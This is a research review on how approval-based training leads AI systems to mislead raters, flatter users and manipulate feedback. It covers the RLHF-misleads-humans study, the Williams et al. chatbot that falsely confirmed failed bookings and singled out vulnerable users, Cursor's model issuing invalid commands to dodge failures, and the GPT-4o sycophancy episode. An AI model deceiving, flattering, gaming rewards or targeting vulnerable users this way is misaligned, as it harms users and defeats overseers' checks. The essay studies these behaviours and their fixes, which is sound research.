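Engagement can also rise without users becoming easier to please. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found that X's feed favors posts users disagree with, possibly because users reply to argue. Their replies reward the system even if the posts annoy them and leave their values unchanged.

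These experiments do not directly support the claim that a platform's system learned to change its users because doing so increased its reward. Some of the conditions for such learning do exist. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning improved real recommenders' performance. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization (2025)* also reports a controlled experiment on how personalization and rewards for engagement jointly affect polarization. But a ranking rule can polarize its audience without having been trained to do so.

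The conservative tilt at X may have arisen because the system learned that changing users' views increases engagement, or because it promotes posts that attract many replies. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. To tell these explanations apart using Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, someone would have to retrain the system on users whose interests its recommendations could not change, and see whether it recommended different posts. Outside researchers cannot do this with X's system. The company could try, but it would first need a realistic model of how its users change.

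## Answers that win approval without being right

Recommender systems often have no better signal than clicks, which reveal little about whether a post is true. Chatbot developers can pay people to judge whether an answer is correct, but a rater may have only a few minutes or know little about the subject. A model can then win more approval without getting more answers right.

### Two ways to raise approval

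Suppose a model answers a share *c* of its questions correctly. A rater approves a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

approval rate = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If a model answers half of its questions correctly, and the rater approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the rater approves 65% of all answers. If the model learns to get ten more questions in every hundred right, the rater approves nine of those ten answers instead of four, so approval rises by 5 percentage points. If the model instead learns to make its wrong answers so convincing that the rater approves 60% of them, approval rises by 10 percentage points, though the model is no more accurate.

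The reward for being right is the difference between *t* and *f*. An expert with unlimited time would approve nearly every correct answer and hardly any wrong ones, so the difference would be close to 1. It shrinks as raters become busier or less informed, and at zero a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one. A model may also learn a confident style more easily than it learns tax law. Training can therefore raise persuasiveness faster than correctness, even if every rater does their best.

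### Raters with three minutes, or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by having people judge the output of language models before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

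For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this task. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how raters tested programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

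The 35 people who judged the answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had trained both groups, dropped candidates who did badly, and paid more for correct judgments. Raters did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They stated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

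| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

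The last row covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong. In the formula, *f* rose by 18 to 24 points while *c* hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On the questions, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly in approvals with 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew how hard the problems were. These figures are rough because the payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing "unsure".

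Lack of effort does not explain the errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer checking programs after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the raters in every setup, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

### How the wrong answers passed

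Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to journals, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

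The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Raters had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests and left the rater completely sure it was correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfectly accurate reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved increased far less than before. On the questions, this reward gave the model no incentive to improve its arguments, which were often too weak for raters to tell whether an answer was right. On the programs, raters' confidence became a better predictor of whether they were right.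 This suggests that the main cause of the problem is the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers then tried to detect the misleading programs by examining the model's internal activations. A similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their method did little better than chance on the RLHF model, so a method that catches planted deception may not catch misleading programs that result from RLHF.

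### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original code and argued that training had given the model little chance to be right. Training used passages cut so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

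They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages and used a newer language model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, so the newer model may explain part of the difference.

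Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions these features and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

Both sets of results fit the approval formula. A reward model without access to the passage can barely distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one with an equally good argument, so an answer's reward depends almost entirely on how right it sounds. Once the passage was available, correct answers received more reward, and the model being trained learned to give them.

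The original experiment is therefore good evidence that attentive people with little time will approve many more wrong answers from a model trained this way. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming result has similar but less severe problems. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task with fixes or repeat the human study. The corrected model gets fewer questions wrong, but its wrong answers could still be very convincing.

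Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains mathematically why a model might switch suddenly from truthful answers to persuasive ones. When two kinds of answer earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can reverse which earns more, and the best policy jumps from one to the other. If raters can barely distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, a slight preference for a confident tone could be enough to cause the switch.

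### How a preference for agreement grows

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because it agrees with the person who asked. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the replies into those that endorse it and those that correct it.

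In their idealized version of RLHF, training takes the probability that the base model would give a reply *y* and adjusts it according to the reward *r*(*y*):

new probability of *y* = (old probability of *y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards, and *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If *p* is the share of the base model's replies that endorse the false belief, it follows that

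change in the share that endorse it = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among the endorsing replies and *m*₀ is the average among the correcting ones. Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Suppose the base model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every endorsing reply 1 point and every correcting reply 0. At β = 1, the trained model endorses the belief about 40% of the time, and at β = 2 about 65%. If the base model never endorses the belief (*p* = 0), the trained model never does either.

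When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on which group of replies has the higher average reward. When β is large, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting reply earns 1 point, while 90% of the endorsing replies earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5, for an average of 0.5. Training reduces endorsement from 20% to about 19% at β = 0.1, but raises it to about 59% at β = 1. A developer who saw a small improvement after light training could therefore wrongly expect more training to help further.

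Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the raters. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons by assuming that the log-odds of a rater preferring one reply over another equal the difference between their rewards. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one can favor one group over the other. If the assumption holds, endorsing replies get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in their favor are positive. If it holds only roughly, the raters' bias toward endorsing replies has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

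Light training can make a model less sycophantic even if raters prefer the endorsing reply in most of these comparisons. Suppose raters prefer each of nine endorsing replies to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, which is offensive, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and light training would reduce sycophancy.

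Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the remaining majority, where corrections had scored higher.

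### Taking the bonus away

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if this is negative

In the simple example with rewards of 1 and 0, λ is 1, so all replies earn the same reward and the model goes back to endorsing the belief 20% of the time. Among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, this one is provably the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of the rest of what the model learned.

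The penalty does not remove the base model's existing sycophancy. It also requires a program that recognizes agreement, and a model in training may find ways to agree that the program misses, such as presenting only the facts that favor the user. A bigger difficulty is that the developer must know which beliefs are false. That may be feasible for trivia, but it is much harder where developers rely on raters because they have no other way to check the answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

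They suggest that a rater might favor agreement because the rater shares the prompt writer's belief, or because a supportive reply seems kinder, even if the rater knows the belief is false. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but have not tested this. The theory takes the raters' preferences as given, so its formula is the same whether a rater held a false belief all along or the winning reply persuaded the rater of it.

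### Advice that flatters and still informs

A sycophantic answer's effect on its reader may depend on what else the answer contains. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy and also measured its effects on users. Their experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot only with a non-sycophantic one, so it does not show how people would have judged their conflicts without any chatbot.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without advice, others after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

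The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and it flattered people on all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. Participants' decisions probably converged because the chatbot also told them things they had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

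Sycophancy still reduced how far people moved away from their leanings. The chatbot with the extra instruction was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. But it did not push people significantly further toward those leanings than if they had decided alone. A flattering adviser can therefore be better than no adviser, though worse than a franker one.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic version higher. The two findings are compatible, because Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot that already flattered people. Approval may peak at a moderate level of flattery. If so, training on ratings would push a model toward that level and no further. This is less alarming than flattery that keeps increasing, but the model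 would still be sycophantic.

People can also like advice that does not change their behaviour, so a high rating is not proof of influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they donated.

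### Persuasion by number of claims

AI systems can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy issue by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

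The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A developer who trained a model on how much people felt they had learned would reward both kinds of claim.

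People can even give higher ratings to an AI that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed beliefs substantially, but participants rated the pro-conspiracy chatbot as more informative and more collaborative. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect of the pro-conspiracy chatbot on beliefs.

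These experiments put people in conversations meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

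Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later.

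### From voters to raters

Raters lack much of the protection that voters have. Chatbot users can ignore a subject or change it, but a rater's job requires reading whatever the model writes. This makes raters more like the participants in the open conversation than those who received covert arguments. The fading of persuasion over time does not help much either, because a rating enters the training data as soon as the rater submits it, and the reward model will keep using it even if the rater has changed their mind by the following week.

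Small effects also matter more in training than in an election. A style that wins over only one rater in a hundred can still bias a reward model, because the model learns from many raters, and their random mistakes tend to cancel out while a shared bias does not. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the reward is always multiplied by β, which measures how strongly training optimizes for it. A reward gap one-tenth the size therefore has the same effect if β is ten times as large.

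In other ways, raters should be harder to sway than voters. Many of them judge matters of fact, which they can look up, and they may have instructions, training and a financial reason to be accurate. Knowledge seems to help a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues also had training and bonuses, and they could consult the passage or run the program. They still approved 48% to 70% of the model's wrong outputs after RLHF.

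That study also doesn't show whether rating a model's outputs changes the raters' standards. The same people judged outputs from both versions of the model without knowing which was which, so the extra approvals came from differences between the outputs, not from a gradual change in their standards. The studies of users and voters measured opinions and decisions, not the standards people use to judge an AI system's work. To test whether those standards change, researchers could have raters judge a fixed set of answers with known errors on their first day and again six months later, then compare the results with those of people who had spent those months rating a different model.

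## Training that rewards acting on the person who gives the feedback

A model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users who rate their own conversations have often told the model about their worries, opinions and plans, so training on their ratings can reward the model for working out which users are easy to sway and treating them differently.

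### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that can influence the process that calculates their reward. In its main example, a simulated robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The robot's designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user on the grid will correct these values if the robot passes by, and the robot can also flip them itself by standing on certain tiles.

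Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. A robot that accepts the correction can earn 1 point per step by delivering the diamond. One that avoids the user and delivers the rocks can earn 2. The best strategy is to set both values to +1 and deliver everything, which earns 3.

Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" to mean a system influencing how people train or update its reward, as the robot does when it avoids the user. They treat tampering with the information the reward program receives as a separate problem. When a person supplies the reward, feedback tampering in their sense roughly corresponds to changing what the person wants, and tampering with the information corresponds to changing what the person believes. Both count as feedback tampering in the broader sense.

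They exclude ordinary gaming, in which a system exploits a badly designed reward without tampering with the process that produces it. For example, a cleaning robot that earned a point for every piece of litter it picked up would be gaming its reward if it emptied the bin and picked the litter up again.

### Means and side effects

A causal diagram can help to separate influence that raises a system's score from influence that is only a side effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks:

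posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the first path, since people click on posts that interest them. The second may reward the system for changing the user's opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

Suppose the recommender's only optimal policy is to show a woman angry posts. They make her angry, and she clicks on 50% of them. Now imagine she sees the same posts in the mood that calm posts would have left her in. If she would click on only 30%, the other 20 percentage points depend on her anger, and the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over her mood. If she would still click on 50%, her anger is a side effect.

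In symbols, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

E[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*]

for some alternative decision *d*. Here *U* is the system's score, *X* is the user's mood, and *X*_d is the mood that *d* would have produced. The left side changes the mood but keeps the posts the same. This definition is narrower than the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' formal model, which also counts side effects.

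A diagram can rule out such an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. It also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the recommender's incentive requires that posts affect opinions and that the changed opinions affect the score. Designers can try to remove the second effect, for instance with the objectives proposed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). But this may not help if the score still depends on a proxy for those opinions. If anxious people stay online longer, a system rewarded for longer sessions may choose the same posts as one rewarded for making people anxious.

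A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings has a similar diagram. Its reply affects what the user believes and feels, which affects the rating.

### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce this behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas standard RLHF needs comparisons between answers.

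The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants support for a harmful habit or urge | Encourage it and leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
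| Advice about an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks, so that users went ahead much more often |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before training, the chatbot nearly always behaved acceptably, though it gave some bad advice about actions and often agreed with users' political views. The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The method can only reinforce replies the model produces, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones, so this result was not guaranteed. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

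The booking setting shows why approval can reward deception. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. They could not see whether the booking had worked, so a false confirmation earned the same approval as a real one.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people in a therapy-style chat would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in that setting with a mix of simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also saw background notes suggesting that users in the first group were gullible or overly dependent on it and that those in the second were independent.

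Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do this even when the notes did not describe those users as gullible.

Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot would get 98 approvals by giving everyone sound advice, or two by giving everyone encouragement. If it can tell the groups apart, it can get all 100. Training on user approval therefore rewards treating the groups differently, because the chatbot gains a little approval without losing any from the majority.

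A chatbot may instead become more agreeable with everyone if it cannot tell what each user wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to be empathetic with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

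The original model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it had become more likely to side with either group.

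Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. The share of at-fault posters the model sided with rose by 11 percentage points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask. When the model had access to users' goals during training, it mostly singled out those seeking validation, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

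In the simple arithmetic above, a model that could not tell users apart would side with the majority. Zhang and colleagues' model did not, perhaps because it rarely produced critical replies during training, so users who would have preferred them had little chance to reward them.

### Two fixes that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training, mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public datasets into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy-style chats, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

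They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving this judge a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits did not reliably add up when versions were combined.

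In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often missed this, and users would probably find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter failed for a different reason. The judge caught much of the harmful behavior, but the chatbot still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations the judge had accepted. A filter can remove the worst examples and still leave enough milder ones to push training in the same direction.

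### Why ordinary tests missed the behavior

When Williams and colleagues ran their most harmful models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often differed little from the original model's. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful encouragement, the differences disappeared, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behavior. Safety training improved the test scores without fixing the behavior in the therapy-style chats, so a developer who relied on the scores could have concluded that it had worked.

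The models Zhang and colleagues trained also scored about the same as before on common tests of sycophancy and empathy. The researchers found the change by comparing replies to people who were at fault with replies to people who were not. They therefore recommend testing models on each group separately and including people who explicitly ask for honesty.

AI judges can do better if they see conversations like those used in training. The judges recognized blatant harm in the therapy-style and political settings but could miss subtler steering in the other two. Outside auditors would also need access to the training situations, which usually only the developer has.

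Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had not used such reasoning. Sometimes it wrote that it should manipulate users for their own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so these statements may not be evidence of intent.

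### How much simulated users can show

An obvious objection is that all the feedback came not from real people but from language models that played the users and followed instructions about what to like. Williams and colleagues also admit that some settings were unrealistic. In the advice setting, for instance, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and so rated the chatbot more highly later in the conversation.

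They reply that the experiment does not depend on most users behaving this way. People may reward validation, give a rating before the harm appears, or fail to see what the chatbot has done. A model might learn to identify such users even if they are a small minority. Repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real raters can be misled, and argue that users should be easier to exploit than raters because the model has more information about them.

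The argument about minorities is plausible, but the experiment made minorities easier to find and exploit than they might be in practice. The simulated users had consistently different backgrounds and reliably rewarded the wrong behavior, while real people give ratings rarely and inconsistently. The support from Wen and colleagues is also weaker than it first seemed, because critics later found problems with how their models were trained.

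Some evidence from real users suggests that the concern is plausible. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. That is well below 2%, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the share of vulnerable users fell. Users also rated conversations more favorably than average when those conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. However, a vulnerable person will not necessarily reward harmful advice, and these data do not show what a model would learn from such ratings.

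### Training on real users' reactions

Several companies have trained models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

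They then compared three versions with real users. Giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7% but lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%. A larger weight increased hearts by 28% but lowered the score by about 16%. The chatbot also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The model also began saying goodbye too often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized version, which sometimes said goodbye over and over. This looks more like gaming than tampering, because the model had learned to use a phrase that accompanied approval. The experiment didn't measure whether the warmer tone changed users' judgment or just pleased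 them.

Later work at Meta was more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for social chat. They found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up favored long answers over clarifying questions and picked up the flattery common at the end of conversations. So they used these predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

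When one version answered user messages, their reward model preferred its replies 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but a measure of how deeply users engaged with that version fell by 2.9%. They now aim to keep this rate below 65%. That may prevent the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward model, but engagement is a poor check on the chatbot's influence over users, because it could increase engagement by making them more dependent.

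Programming assistants provide another test, since users can often see whether code works. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor trains its coding model on user responses and can release a new version every five hours. Training originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

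The invalid commands fit the definition of feedback tampering well, although the model affected the data collection rather than anyone's beliefs. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures, and changed the reward to stop the decline in edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get something done and will object if it fails. The argument is reasonable for code that visibly breaks, but real users offer less protection when they cannot see the failure, as in the booking setting.

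### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used other rewards, including one that had helped limit sycophancy. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened that reward's influence, and that user ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. But this was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode therefore can't show how much the ratings contributed on their own, or whether the model gained approval by changing people's judgment.

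OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the release, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was a weak check because it partly relied on the same kind of approval as the training. A model that earns more thumbs-up ratings by flattering people will also do better on a test that counts those ratings. The expert testers could notice a problem because they judged whether the behavior seemed right, not only whether they enjoyed it.

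By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try models before release. It also said it would block a release over behavioral problems even if trial results looked good.

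In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret. But, as with recommenders, a longer horizon can also increase the reward for influencing users.

### Why a stimulator does not learn to win consent

In a conventional brain stimulator, the current affects the patient's mood, which affects their consent, but no causal link leads back to the device. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the effect on consent is a side effect for the device, however serious it is for the patient. Adjusting the current according to the patient's ratings would add a link from the patient back to the device.

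Everitt and colleagues compare reward tampering to experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains until they forgot to eat. They also mention human cases, including a pain patient who stimulated herself compulsively. In those cases, the one being stimulated controlled the button, whereas an AI system that learns from a person's approval controls what that person experiences.

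This difference affects whether safeguards keep working. If doctors find that a certain current makes patients overconfident, they can lower it, and the stimulator won't adapt to get consent another way, as the booking chatbot did when the filter stopped it from lying. A stimulator also won't learn which patients are easiest to influence and treat them differently, so doctors can estimate its effects accurately if they test enough patients. A chatbot that behaves well with 98% of its users could pass a similar test and still harm the other 2%.

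## Training designs that remove the reason to influence the overseer

When Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Blocking one kind of influence at a time tends to fail because training still rewards the kinds that remain. Researchers have therefore proposed training methods under which influencing the overseer should not raise the score, including decoupled approval, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and path-specific objectives. Another proposal, bounded influence, keeps the reward unchanged but limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences.

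Removing a system's reason to seek influence doesn't necessarily limit the influence it has. A chatbot that gains nothing by swaying its raters may still sway them by accident, and their ratings would be just as unreliable as if it had done so deliberately.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to make the user give high ratings or want simpler things. Ordinary training encourages this because the user rates each action after it happens, when it may already have changed them.

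Decoupled approval separates what the system does from what it asks about. At each step:

1. The system draws an action at random from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action from the same policy, the query, and asks the person to rate that one.
3. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

The person is supposed to consider long-term consequences when rating a query, so training only has to maximize the rating at the current step.

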